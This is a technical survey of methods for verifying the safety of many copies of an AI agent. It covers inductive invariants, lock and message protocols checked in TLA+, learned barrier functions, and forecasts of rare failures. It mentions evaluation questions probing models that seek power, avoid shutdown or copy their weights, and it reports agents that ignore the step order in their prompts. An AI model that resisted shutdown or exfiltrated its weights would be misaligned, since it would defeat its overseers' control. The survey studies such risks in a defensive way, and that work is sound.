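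Forcing every volunteer to guard would not help. All copies start with the same health and use the same network, so they would all guard in the first round and their health would fall to 1. In the second round they would all make the same choice, and either choice would kill them all. The colony survives only if identical copies do different things, and nothing in the template ensures that they will.

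The abstract model made these checks slower. With two tracked copies, they took 0.66 seconds for one step, 3.60 for two, 16.90 for four and 20.59 for five. With three tracked copies, the check for five steps took almost 37 minutes. The checks for three and six steps timed out with both two and three tracked copies. These timeouts don't affect the result here, because copies that die in the first round are still dead in the third and sixth. If the property had failed later or not at all, the timeouts would have left the question unanswered.

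### Bounded time, small networks and no counting

This study shows that a proof can cover a neural network and any number of agents together. But the network is so small that it hardly tests the method. Health has only five possible values, so a five-row table could replace the network.

The limit on time is harder to remove. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a system can ever reach a given condition. Their result concerns a network combined with its environment, so it does not depend on having many agents. Restricting properties to a fixed number of steps makes the problem decidable, but it is still at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory.

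This method can't check the quota example from the beginning. Whether a fleet exceeds 1,000 requests a minute depends on how many copies send requests, and in these models neither the copies nor the environment has access to that number. If every copy sends three requests a minute, a fleet of 333 stays within the quota and a fleet of 334 exceeds it, but both produce the same set of actions, so no property in the model can distinguish them. Counter abstraction would preserve the difference, but it can't represent the network.

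Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, can check properties over unlimited time, for agents whose recurrent networks carry information from one step to the next. To prove that a property always holds, they search for a set of states that contains the start, where every state has the property and no step leads out of the set. To refute a claim that something eventually happens, they look for a run that returns to an earlier state before the event has happened, since the agent could repeat that loop forever. The general problem is undecidable, so these searches sometimes end without an answer.

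One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. A network with two recurrent layers of 16 units provably keeps the pole balanced indefinitely, and each of the four checks took less than 12 seconds. With a single layer of 32 units, two of the four checks reached the 10,000-second time limit.

However, their method is defined for a fixed number of agents. The experiments that checked properties over unlimited time all used a single agent. Only one task had several agents, either two or four, which had to spread out over the same number of landmarks. Its properties covered a limited number of steps, and run times grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

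| | Kouvaros and colleagues (2024) | Hosseini and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Any | Fixed; 1, 2 or 4 in the experiments |
| Length of runs | Fixed; at most 6 steps in the experiments | Unlimited for one agent; limited in the task with several |
| Does the network have memory? | No | Yes |
| Largest network tested | Two layers of 4 units | Two layers of 32 units |
| Can the method end without an answer? | Only by running out of time | Yes |

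Faster software alone would not be enough to verify the landmark task for every number of agents, n. Each agent's network receives the positions of all agents and landmarks, so adding agents adds inputs. A network built for four agents can't run in a fleet of five, so there is no single template to verify for every n. The guarding network avoids this problem because its only input is its own agent's health.

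For a fleet of language-model agents, backward search can cover every fleet size and runs of any length if the template replaces the language model with nondeterministic choices and the rest of the model is monotone. The proof must then rely entirely on the lock, the permissions and the other rules around the agents. If the fleet's safety depends on what the network has learned, no method described here covers both an arbitrary number of copies and unlimited time.

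## Proving an invariant that holds for every number of copies

Cutoff theorems cover only certain classes of template, and a backward search may never end if copies carry unbounded data, such as a running total of tokens used. An engineer can still prove a safety property in such cases by finding an inductive invariant. *Ivy* (Padon, McMillan and colleagues, 2016) gives three conditions for such an invariant. It must be true in every starting state, it must imply the safety property, and every step from a state where it is true must lead to another state where it is true. The invariant, and therefore the safety property, then holds throughout every run.

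### The merge lock by hand

In the merge lock, the statement "at most one copy is merging" is true in every reachable state, whatever the fleet size, but it is not inductive. Suppose the lock is free while one copy is merging and another is waiting. The statement is true, but the waiting copy can take the lock, and then two copies are merging. The fleet never reaches that starting state, but the statement alone doesn't rule it out. Verification researchers call such a starting state a counterexample to induction.

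A second statement, "if the lock is free, nobody is merging", closes the gap. At the start the lock is free and every copy is working, so both statements are true. It remains to check each action for an arbitrary copy i, assuming that both statements were true before it:

| Copy i's action | At most one copy is merging | If the lock is free, nobody is merging |
|---|---|---|
| ask | Still true, because the same copies are merging as before | Still true, because neither the lock nor the merging copies have changed |
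| take | The lock was free, so nobody was merging, and now only i is | True, because the lock is now taken |
| release | Still true, because one copy fewer is merging | Only i was merging, so now nobody is |

Neither statement is inductive alone. Taking the lock preserves the first statement only because the second was true beforehand, and releasing the lock preserves the second only because the first was true. For example, if two copies are merging while the lock is taken, the second statement is true, but it becomes false when one of them releases the lock.

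The table doesn't depend on the number of other copies, so the proof holds for every n. The earlier backward search found essentially the same invariant. In any fleet of two or more copies, both statements are true in exactly the states that cover none of the search's four minimal states.

An engineer who adds an action to the template needs to check only that action. A crash that leaves the lock taken keeps both statements true. A time limit that frees the lock while a slow copy is still merging makes the second one false, so the engineer can see where the design went wrong.

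The faulty lock, in which checking and taking are separate steps, has no inductive invariant that implies the property. Such an invariant would have to exclude every state on the path that the backward search found. The last of these is the starting state of a fleet of two, and an invariant must hold in every starting state.

### Statements about every copy

A solver can check this if the statements use variables for copies. The first becomes "for every two different copies i and j, i and j are not both merging", and the second becomes "for every copy i, if the lock is free, i is not merging". The solver then searches for a state in which both are true and a step from that state that makes either one false.

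Such a counterexample needs at most three copies: the one that acts and the two that end up merging. We can delete the others because a statement about every copy or every pair remains true in a smaller group. The solver therefore only has to check single steps in fleets of up to three copies. This limit resembles a cutoff but applies to one step at a time, so it can exist even when nobody knows a cutoff for whole runs.

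Ivy, the tool by Padon and colleagues, uses a modelling language that keeps this kind of check decidable for much richer systems. The check always ends with a proof or a finite counterexample. To make this possible, the language limits how functions connect different kinds of object. For example, a model may have a function from nodes to their IDs, but not another from IDs back to nodes, because together they could generate endlessly many objects to examine. The language also has no arithmetic, so a model cannot count votes to establish a majority. A common workaround is to treat each majority as an object and assume that any two majorities share a member.

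The language can still express any computation, so no algorithm can find an invariant for every safe model. Ivy relies on the user to guide the search. It draws each counterexample to induction as a graph, and the user decides whether it reveals a bug, a wrong statement or a state that can't occur. If the state can't occur, the user marks the irrelevant details, and Ivy generates a new statement that excludes every state with the remaining details.

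Padon and colleagues demonstrate this on a protocol that elects a leader in a ring of any size. Each node sends its ID to the next node, and nodes pass on only IDs higher than their own. A node that receives its own ID becomes the leader. "There is at most one leader" isn't inductive, but it becomes so with three more statements:

1. A leader has the highest ID in the ring.
2. A node's own ID can be waiting for it only if no other node has a higher one.
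3. An ID never gets past a node with a higher ID.

Before suggesting a statement, Ivy tests it on all runs up to a length that the user chooses, in rings of every size. If that length is too short, Ivy can suggest a false statement. With a limit of two steps, it would have suggested that a ring with two or more nodes never has a leader, because an election takes more than two steps. A user who accepted this would lose time but couldn't obtain a false proof, because the final check covers runs of any length.

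The first model of the leader-election protocol omitted the assumption that IDs are unique, and Ivy found a run of four steps in which two nodes with the same ID both became leader. Copies of one AI model start out identical, so the environment has to give them different IDs for the proof to apply.

Padon and colleagues verified six protocols this way. One was a lock server with any number of clients, whose messages can arrive out of order. Another was Chord, which keeps a changing set of computers connected in a ring. An earlier proof of Chord covered at most eight participants.

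Felli and colleagues also automate the search for the invariant, for the class of multi-agent systems that includes their robots and cannon. They describe the fleet as an array with one entry per agent and search backwards from the forbidden states, using formulas instead of counts. For the merge lock, one formula would be "the lock is free, some copy i is waiting and another copy j is merging". If the search ends without reaching a starting state, the statement that none of the collected formulas holds is an inductive invariant.

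This method needs no cutoff, whereas the cutoff procedure for some of the same systems stops without an answer if a preliminary test fails. Felli and colleagues guarantee that their search ends if the guards and the forbidden condition meet a requirement on their form, which they call locality. They can also leave background facts unspecified. For example, their model allows snow to block some of the robots' paths without specifying which ones, so a proof of safety covers every possible pattern of snow.

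### Replacing numbers with yes-or-no facts

Predicate abstraction handles data that can take infinitely many values by replacing a number with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about it. Suppose each copy keeps a total of the tokens it has used, and one call to a language model uses between 1 and 5,000 tokens. A copy may start a call only if its total is at most 995,000. The goal is to prove that no total ever exceeds 1,000,000.

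Two questions are enough: is the total at most 995,000, and is it at most 1,000,000? They divide all possible totals into three groups:

| Total spent | Can the copy start a call? | Where the total can be after a call |
|---|---|---|
| At most 995,000 | Yes | At most 1,000,000 |
| From 995,001 to 1,000,000 | No | No call possible |
| Above 1,000,000 | No | No call possible |

Every copy starts at 0, and no call leads into the last group, so the property holds. If the engineer asked only the second question, the abstract model wouldn't show whether a copy with a total below 1,000,000 may still start a call. It would have to allow the call, and the checker would report an overrun that can't happen. The usual remedy is to add a question that distinguishes the false alarm from real behaviour, as the first question does here.

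The template now has finitely many local states, so the methods for any number of copies apply again. Kouvaros and Lomuscio combine the two techniques this way in *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction* (2017) and apply them to a version of the railway tunnel with unbounded data.

A liveness proof may still need information that the abstraction discards. Each call uses at least one token, so a real copy eventually runs out of budget. In the abstract model, a copy can stay in the first group forever because the model no longer records that the total is rising.

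### Language models that propose invariants

Finding the extra statements requires creativity and can take experts weeks or months, but a solver can check a proposal mechanically. Language models are therefore suited to proposing them, since the solver can reject their mistakes. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested such a combination on 29 protocols in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*.

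The IC3Syn tool divides the search for an invariant into small tasks. A model checker finds a state that satisfies every statement accepted so far but is one step from a violation. It then looks for predecessors of that state, and if it traces them back to a starting state, the protocol has a bug. Otherwise, the language model proposes 10 to 15 statements that would exclude the state. The checkers discard any that are false in a reachable state and add one only if the protocol's steps preserve it, given the statements already accepted. The search ends when the accepted statements together are inductive.

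In one test protocol, several nodes decide together whether to commit or abort a change. When Cao and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant, it made 44 attempts before time ran out. Each candidate had 13 to 26 parts, many of them correct. But the model often included the claim that an abort signal goes out only if some node hasn't voted yes. This is false, because a node can vote yes and then crash. The checker's feedback didn't show which part was wrong, so the attempts never converged. With IC3Syn, the same model needed two calls, and the search took 171 seconds.

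| Method | Protocols solved |
|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 29 |
| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model | 27 of 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, asked for complete invariants | 23 of 29 |
| IC3PO, which exploits symmetry between nodes | 26 of 29 |
| Endive, which needs building blocks written by an expert | 24 of 28 |
| SWISS, which searches a space of possible invariants | 17 of 29 |

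The time limit was ten minutes, or two hours for the two hardest protocols. IC3PO was often faster than IC3Syn on the protocols IC3PO could solve, so the advantage of using the language model is that it helps solve the few hard protocols that the other tools could not.

IC3Syn checks its statements only on small instances with a fixed number of nodes, so its results don't prove that an invariant holds for every n. Cao and colleagues therefore used the proof checker TLAPS to prove all 29 invariants for any number of nodes. Language-model agents wrote most of these proofs. The longest proof was for a protocol based on the one that MongoDB uses to keep copies of a database consistent. It had over 3,000 lines, none written directly by a person. IC3Syn had taken 75 minutes to find that protocol's invariant. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) also used language models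 to help with proofs, but for distributed protocols it started from invariants that other researchers had already proved.

The success rate would probably be lower on a new protocol, because most of the test protocols come from a public collection and the language model may have seen some of their invariants in training. This doesn't weaken the proofs, because TLAPS checked them regardless of where the invariants came from.

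### Contracts between copies

An invariant describes the whole fleet, while a contract describes what one copy guarantees and what it requires of the others. Suppose many copies edit a shared configuration file, which is valid at the start. Each copy guarantees that it leaves the file valid whenever it writes to it. It might fail to do so after reading a corrupted file, so its contract is conditional: the copy meets its guarantee at each step, provided that every copy has met its guarantee at all earlier steps.

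Induction over time shows that no copy ever breaks its promise. At the first step, the condition in the contract is empty, so each copy must keep its promise without relying on the others. At any later step, if every copy has kept its promise so far, the condition is met, so every copy must keep its promise at that step too. The argument is not circular, even though copy 1 relies on copy 2 and copy 2 relies on copy 1, because each step relies only on earlier ones.

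The engineer checks the contract for one copy working on an arbitrary valid file, and the result holds for any number of copies. But everything that writes to the file needs such a contract. A single script without one can corrupt the file, and the contracts then no longer guarantee how any of the copies will behave.

The condition must also concern only earlier steps. Suppose two copies act in rounds, and each promises not to merge in a round if the other doesn't merge in that round. If both merge in the same round, neither has violated its contract, because the condition was false for both.

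Induction fails for liveness properties for a similar reason. Suppose two copies review the same change, and each promises to publish its review eventually if the other eventually does too. If both wait forever, both keep their promises, but neither review is published. At every step, each copy could still publish later, so there is no first step at which a promise is broken, and induction over steps cannot rule this outcome out.

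Ordering the copies fixes this example. If the environment numbers them, copy 1 can guarantee unconditionally that it will publish, and every other copy can guarantee that it will publish once all lower-numbered copies have. The proof then uses induction over the copies instead of over time.

### A certificate learned on eight agents

A contract of this kind appears in work on drones that must avoid collisions. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, use a control barrier function, which gives each agent a score h based on its own state and that of its surroundings. The function must be such that no collision is possible while every agent's score is at least 0. The agents' control policy must also keep the score from falling too fast:

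dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the score changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In the experiments α(h) was h, so the score could fall no faster than h(0)e⁻ᵗ, which approaches 0 but never reaches it. The score also depends on how an agent's neighbours move, so an agent can rely on this condition only if its neighbours follow the same policy.

Zhang and colleagues prove that one such function keeps a fleet of any size safe indefinitely if every agent starts with a score of at least 0. The fleet size doesn't matter because an agent's score depends only on neighbours within a fixed sensing radius, and only a limited number of agents fit into that space without colliding. The proof divides time at the moments when some agent's set of neighbours changes. The condition keeps every score from falling below 0 between these moments. The score can't jump when the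 neighbours change, because an agent at the edge of the sensing radius has no influence on it. Induction over the intervals extends the result to the whole run. The theorem for the method's predecessor, in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), applied only to a given number of agents.

But the theorem assumes that the function meets its conditions in every possible state, and nobody has proved this for the function used in the experiments. That function is a neural network, which Zhang and colleagues trained together with the control policy in simulations with eight agents. Training penalised violations only in sampled states, so even a perfect result would leave all other states unchecked. The network also meets the requirement that distant agents have no influence only approximately, because its formula gives them weights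 that approach zero but can't equal it.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the policy on up to 1,024 simulated agents in an area of fixed size and reported a safety rate above 80 percent with more than 1,000 agents. The safety rate is the share of agents that never collided, so at 80 percent, about 205 of 1,024 agents would collide. In larger areas with 128 obstacles, more than 98 percent of 1,024 agents reached their goals without colliding, which leaves up to 20 that did not. Under the theorem's conditions there would be no collisions, so at least one condition failed in these simulations. Either the learned function was not valid everywhere, or some agents started with a score below 0, or the simulation's time steps were too coarse for the theorem, which assumes continuous time.

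The policy transferred well from eight agents to a much larger fleet, and it avoided collisions better than the other methods in the densest tests. But the tests covered only particular fleet sizes and layouts, and those with real drones used at most eight.

The theorem does not cover liveness, and the share of agents that reached their goals fell as the area became more crowded. Zhang and colleagues suggest that deadlocks, in which agents block one another and none gives way, are a likely cause. A competing method trained by reinforcement learning brought nearly all agents to their goals, but with many more collisions.

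Verifying the learned function would turn the theorem into a guarantee for a neural policy with any number of agents, over unlimited time. The check would not grow with the number of agents, because it would involve only an agent, its neighbours and their neighbours. But Zhang and colleagues call this verification "difficult, if not impossible". Their networks have layers of up to 256 units and take continuous positions and speeds as input, so they are far more complex than the guarding network that Kouvaros and colleagues verified.

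## What has been proved about language-model agents

In systems of language-model agents, researchers mostly verify the locks, messages and tools around the neural network rather than the network itself. Exhaustive searches and machine-checked proofs are feasible for these parts. Most of the results cover a few agents, or a list of agents that the engineer has to name one by one.

### Verifying the protocol around the language model

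TraceFix, by Xia and colleagues, starts from a task described in plain language. A language model lists the agents, the locks they share and the message channels between them. It then writes a short program for each agent in PlusCal, a notation that translates into the specification language TLA+. The model checker TLC checks every order of steps and every choice the agents could make. If TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the failing run and revises the programs. This repeats until TLC finds no violations. Each agent's prompt then includes its own program.

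In one task, seven agents write a survey paper. In the first version of the system, the data analyst answered one request from each of the four researchers and then stopped. TLC found a 97-step run in which the reviewer sends a researcher's section back for revision and the researcher asks the analyst for data again. Because the analyst has stopped, the researcher waits forever, the reviewer waits for the researcher, and the editor waits for the reviewer. After two repairs, TLC searched 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

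Bollig and colleagues avoid the repair loop by generating all the agents' programs from one description of the whole workflow. In their language, a single agent makes the decision at each branch or loop. For example, a planner decides whether a person should review its plan. If so, the reviewer and the agent that executes the plan can work at the same time, and both report to an orchestrator. If the orchestrator takes messages in order of arrival, it may receive the executor's result before the reviewer's critique, and the workflow then cannot finish correctly. In the generated programs, the planner tells the orchestrator which branch it chose, so the orchestrator waits for the critique first. Bollig and colleagues proved that the generated programs never deadlock, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

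*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) treats the language model as an unconstrained source of actions inside a finite-state machine. A model checker then tests rules about the agent's memory, its tool calls and the points where a person must approve an action.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, assumes the opposite, that a language model always gives the same output for the same input. Khan studies what goes wrong when agents read shared data, spend seconds or minutes generating a response, and then write. For example, an agent may read that a trip starts on 14 June and begin drafting a flight booking while another agent changes the date to 21 June. The first agent then books the wrong flight, although no component has failed. The faulty merge lock had the same gap between checking and acting, but there it could last only milliseconds.

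Khan calls this error stale generation and formalises three others. An agent may plan to use a tool that is no longer available, build on another agent's work that is later withdrawn, or have its actions take effect in the wrong order. Khan wrote programs that detect all four errors, and used Verus, a verifier for Rust code, to prove that they flag an error exactly when its formal definition is met. Khan acknowledges that the programs can miss errors when a language model gives different outputs for the same input, as real models often do, although the errors they flag are still real.

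### How many agents the proofs cover

| Work | What is modelled | Number of agents | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Locks, message channels and each agent's steps | 3 to 7 | No deadlock, no two holders of a lock, no lock or message left over at the end |
| Bollig and colleagues | Messages, branches and loops | Any finite list of named agents | No deadlock |
| Khan | Reads, generation and writes on shared data | 2 in the model-checked examples; no stated limit elsewhere | Detectors match their definitions; some ways of running agents prevent stale generation |
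| Fang | An agent's control flow | One combined state machine | Rules on memory, tool calls and human approval |

Xia and colleagues also limited each message channel to three waiting messages. To check whether this limit hid errors, they reran the five hard tasks with the most channels at limits of three, five and seven. Four tasks passed every time, and the fifth timed out every time. This is some evidence that longer queues don't matter in these tasks, but it isn't evidence about what would happen with an eighth agent.

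Khan's model-checked examples show that the errors can occur with two agents. Unlike model checking, the Verus proofs don't involve listing a program's possible states. They may well hold for any number of agents, but Khan makes no claim about fleet size in the list of contributions.

A proof about one agent can sometimes cover any number of copies. If an agent's software blocks each email until a person has approved it, and no other copy can alter the record of that approval, the rule holds for every copy, however many there are. A proof of a rule about shared memory doesn't extend in this way, because another copy can change the memory between two of the agent's steps.

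A search of arXiv for papers since January 2025 proving results that hold for any number of language-model agents returned five, none of which is presented as such a proof. The search was narrow, so it may have missed one.

The theorem by Bollig and colleagues comes closest to covering any number of agents. It shows that a workflow that meets their typing rules cannot deadlock, whatever finite set of agents it names. An engineer could therefore write a script that produces a workflow for any number of workers the operator chooses, and none of these workflows could deadlock if they all meet the typing rules. But the number of workers has to be fixed before the run starts, and each call to a language model has to return a value of the expected type. Properties other than freedom from deadlock need their own proofs.

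Other recent work relies on testing or estimation. *AgentGuard* (2025) describes a tool that monitors a running agent, builds a probabilistic model of its behaviour and estimates how likely the agent is to fail. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, check agents' messages against the rules of a negotiation before delivering them. With a structured protocol, all their bargaining trials ended in agreement, but the success rate on a different task with three parties was only 4.2 percent.

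### What happened when the agents ran

Xia and colleagues tested TraceFix on 48 tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 designing the protocols. TLC accepted 30 of the protocols at the first attempt and the other 18 after one to four repairs. Only four of the 16 hardest tasks passed at the first attempt. All nine tasks that used locks and no messages did, because the language model reliably made the agents take locks in alphabetical order. Most repairs fixed deadlocks, which often arose because an agent that served the others stopped too early.

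They then ran the tasks with two smaller language models, partly with faults injected. These are the results for the stronger of the two, GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs in each row:

| How the agents coordinated | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock | Lock violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the prompt, with a monitor that rejects undeclared operations | 81.5% | 8.8% | 0 |
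| Prompts based on the protocol, without that monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% | 8 |
| A mediator that handles all locks and messages for the agents | 44.7% | 4.5% | 0 |
| A shared chat room with no coordination tools | 29.3% | 32.6% | 879 |

(In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress.)

TLC had proved that the protocols in the first row can't deadlock, yet about one run in eleven got stuck. Xia and colleagues attribute this to agents that didn't follow the order of steps in their prompts. The monitor checks whether an agent may use a lock or channel, but not whether it does so at the right time. Software did enforce exclusive use of the locks, and no agent violated it in 864 runs across the two language models. Larger models might follow the order more reliably, but the proof would still apply only if they did.

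Verification helped even when protocols were not fully enforced. In 15 tasks, Xia and colleagues compared protocols that had passed the TLC model checker with versions that had failed, using the same monitor for both. Deadlocks or livelocks occurred in 14.1 percent of runs with the protocols that had passed, compared with 31.1 percent with the versions that had failed.

A protocol can also pass because it has become too simple. In five of the 29 repair attempts, TLC had run out of time, and the repairs lowered the limit on waiting messages or simplified how agents retry failed steps in the model. The resulting proof is valid for the simplified protocol, which may omit behaviour that the task needs.

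TLC can't check whether a language model has formalised the right task. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark for translating plain-language planning problems into a formal language. GPT-4o's translations were well formed in 96.1 percent of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8 percent. GPT-4o is old, and current models may do much better, but somebody still has to compare the formal version with what the operator wanted.

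Khan measured how many extra tokens agents use when stale generation is prevented. One method locks the data from the moment an agent reads it until the agent writes. It used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another method lets agents work without locks but rejects a result if the data behind it has changed, which added about 8 percent on one type of task. The proofs that these two methods prevent stale generation are unconditional. A third method skips the final check for operations that only read, so its proof requires every operation to write something. Khan measured a 3 percent rate of undetected stale generation with this method on one type of task.

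Waiting and repeated work could increase steeply in a large fleet. Suppose 100 copies read the same record at once and each needs ten seconds to generate its change. With locks, the last copy waits 990 seconds before it starts. Without locks, one copy succeeds in each round and the rest start again, so in the worst case the fleet needs 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 generations to make 100 changes. Both methods stay safe at every fleet size, but an operator could find them unusable.

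Khan also tested a method for handling withdrawn plans on three families of language models. The method prevented the error in all 120 sessions where a supervising agent withdrew a plan. These sessions came from only two of the families, because the supervising agent never withdrew a plan in the third. Khan verified working code for unavailable tools and misordered actions but tested it only in simulation.

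### What it costs to combine agents

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviews 38 studies and finds that none offers a general method for verifying agents separately and combining the results for any arrangement of agents. Only two of the studies, Fang's and one on assigning tasks to manufacturing robots, verify multi-agent systems. Both reduce the system to a single state machine.

According to the survey, verification gets harder when agents are combined. Checking a fixed property of one agent takes time polynomial in the size of its model. The number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of agents, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete for standard temporal logics.

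Questions about what a group of agents could force to happen are undecidable if the agents remember everything they have observed but cannot see one another's full state. The survey describes this as the realistic case, because language-model agents don't observe each other's internal reasoning.

Many properties of fleets of copies can still be checked despite these results. The PSPACE result concerns k components that may all be different. If the copies are identical and meet in pairs, German and Sistla's algorithm can check every fleet size in polynomial time. The undecidability result concerns properties that involve strategies, and many safety properties don't. For example, the proof that two copies never merge at once covers every strategy, because the template leaves the copies' choices open.

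The survey's negative finding applies only to the 38 studies it reviewed. Repeating its search turned up ten relevant papers that the first search had missed, and neither TraceFix nor the work of Bollig and colleagues is among the 38. Bollig and colleagues' work does handle arbitrary arrangements of agents, but its general theorem concerns deadlock, and properties of the agents' data must be proved separately.

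### From seven agents to any number

TraceFix's lock-only tasks show why checking larger and larger fleets won't be enough. In a task where agents share a codebase, TLC found 525 states with three agents, about 33,000 with five and 2.1 million with seven. The count grew roughly eightfold with each additional agent, and at this rate it would pass 10¹⁵ at 17 agents.

Suppose all copies take locks in the same order, so that no copy asks for a lock that comes before one it already holds. Then some copy can always take a step until all have finished, however many copies and locks there are. If any locks are held, the copy holding the last one in the order can only be waiting for a later lock. Every later lock is free, so that copy can continue. If no locks are held, any unfinished copy can continue. Alphabetical order works, even if it puts "lock10" before "lock2", as long as every copy uses it.

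The argument still assumes that the language models follow the order in their prompts. An engineer can remove this assumption by making the lock server refuse any request for a lock that comes earlier in the order than one the copy already holds. A refused copy isn't stuck, because it can release its locks and start again. The template can then let a copy ask for any lock at any time, and the proof holds for every language model.

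Messages take more work. In another TraceFix task, developers send their changes to a reviewer. In the failed version, the reviewer stops after three approvals, although a developer may need another review if a later test fails. The repaired reviewer keeps a separate "done" flag for each of three named developers and stops once all three are set. This repair is correct for three developers, but a fourth would have no flag and the reviewer could leave too soon. A proof for any number of developers could go as follows:

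1. Replace the developers' separate programs with one template. This is possible only if the programs differ in nothing but names.
2. Replace the three flags with the rule "the reviewer may leave once every developer is done", and the separate channels with one inbox.
3. Remove the limit on waiting messages. If a developer always waits for an answer before asking again, each has at most one open request, so the local state "waiting for review" can stand for the message.
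4. Prove the invariant "if the reviewer has left, every developer is done". It is true at the start, because the reviewer is present. The rule for leaving preserves it, and so does every step by a developer, because a developer that is done takes no more steps.

Then, for any n, no developer can wait for a reviewer that has left. The rule in step 2 depends on the state of every copy, so the model is no longer monotone. The earlier backward search therefore doesn't apply directly, but the invariant proof doesn't require monotonicity.

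The real reviewer needs a reliable way to know that every developer is done. The environment could keep a counter that goes up when a developer starts and down when one finishes. It would also have to refuse new developers after the reviewer has left, since a late arrival would break the invariant. If a developer crashes before finishing, the reviewer waits forever, so the proof doesn't establish that the fleet finishes.

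Combining locks with messages requires another check, because the lock argument relies on copies waiting only for locks. A developer might hold a lock while it waits for a review, and if the reviewer needs that lock to answer, both are stuck. One solution is a rule that the reviewer never takes locks.

TraceFix's protocols are already in TLA+, so an engineer could check such an invariant with TLAPS, the proof checker that Cao and colleagues used for their 29 protocols. Alternatively, the engineer could prove a cutoff and run the repair loop at that size. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* describes earlier research that generates systems this way. In TraceFix, however, the language model rewrites the protocol after each failure, and a repair can introduce a rule that violates the cutoff theorem's conditions, so the engineer would have to recheck those conditions after every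 repair.

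## Estimating failure across a fleet of copies that resemble each other

No proof can rule out every failure. A lock server can stop two copies from merging at once, but it can't stop a copy from misreading a bug report and deleting code that customers need. An operator can at best estimate the rate of such failures from a sample of runs, and then has to work out what that rate means for the whole fleet.

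### From one run to many

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. N runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p equal to one in a million:

| Runs | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 30,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |

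N is the number of runs, not copies. If each of 30,000 copies completes 100 tasks a day, the fleet makes three million runs a day, and a one-in-a-million failure happens almost every day.

Nobody knows p, the probability that a run fails, and tests can only bound it. If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that result would have a 5 percent chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore show only, with 95 percent confidence, that p is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 30,000 runs would produce nine failures on average.

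To be 95 percent confident that 30,000 runs have at most a 5 percent chance of any failure, testers would need about 1.75 million tests without a failure. That is 58 times the number of runs, and the ratio is about the same for any large fleet.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble the real work and don't repeat one another. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 prompts with 100 runs each, the testers have seen 100 situations, so they can say only that fewer than 3 percent of situations reliably cause a failure.

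### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A test that records only pass or fail discards information. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, a single attempt will probably make it look harmless. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one output shows the unwanted behaviour. For a specific output, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. For a broader behaviour, they sample many outputs and count how many show it.

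Much of the risk often comes from the few worst prompts, so the method extrapolates from those. Suppose the worst prompt in a typical 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to about −2.7 for 10,000 prompts and −1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour in about 1.7 percent of outputs, although a test that sampled one output for each of 1,000 prompts would probably have missed it.

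The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. They calculate the chance of at least one failure in a deployment as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N), which is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each prompt.

They tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024, with prompts that sought instructions for making dangerous substances. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test results instead of only the highest ones. Converted from their average errors on a logarithmic scale, the typical errors were:

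| Quantity forecast | Method based on the ten worst prompts | Log-normal comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt in deployment | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 percent of cases. It was too low in 34 percent, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make a developer feel safe without reason.

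Forecasts were more accurate for multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere. They missed the worst probability by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Developers would most need a forecast when no test prompt has made the bad answer more likely than the good one, but on those questions the average error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the log-normal method.

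Forecasts are typically off by a factor of 20, so when the forecast is 1 percent, the true value could easily be 0.05 or 20 percent. That is accurate enough to show that a deployment needs more testing, but not to certify it as safe. The experiments covered deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test set, with prompts from the same source as the tests. In real use, people can change what they ask, and attackers can adapt to the model's refusals.

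The formula also multiplies the prompts' chances of success, so it treats failures as independent once their probabilities are known. It estimates the chance of at least one failure, but not how many failures will happen together.

### One trigger and 15,000 failures

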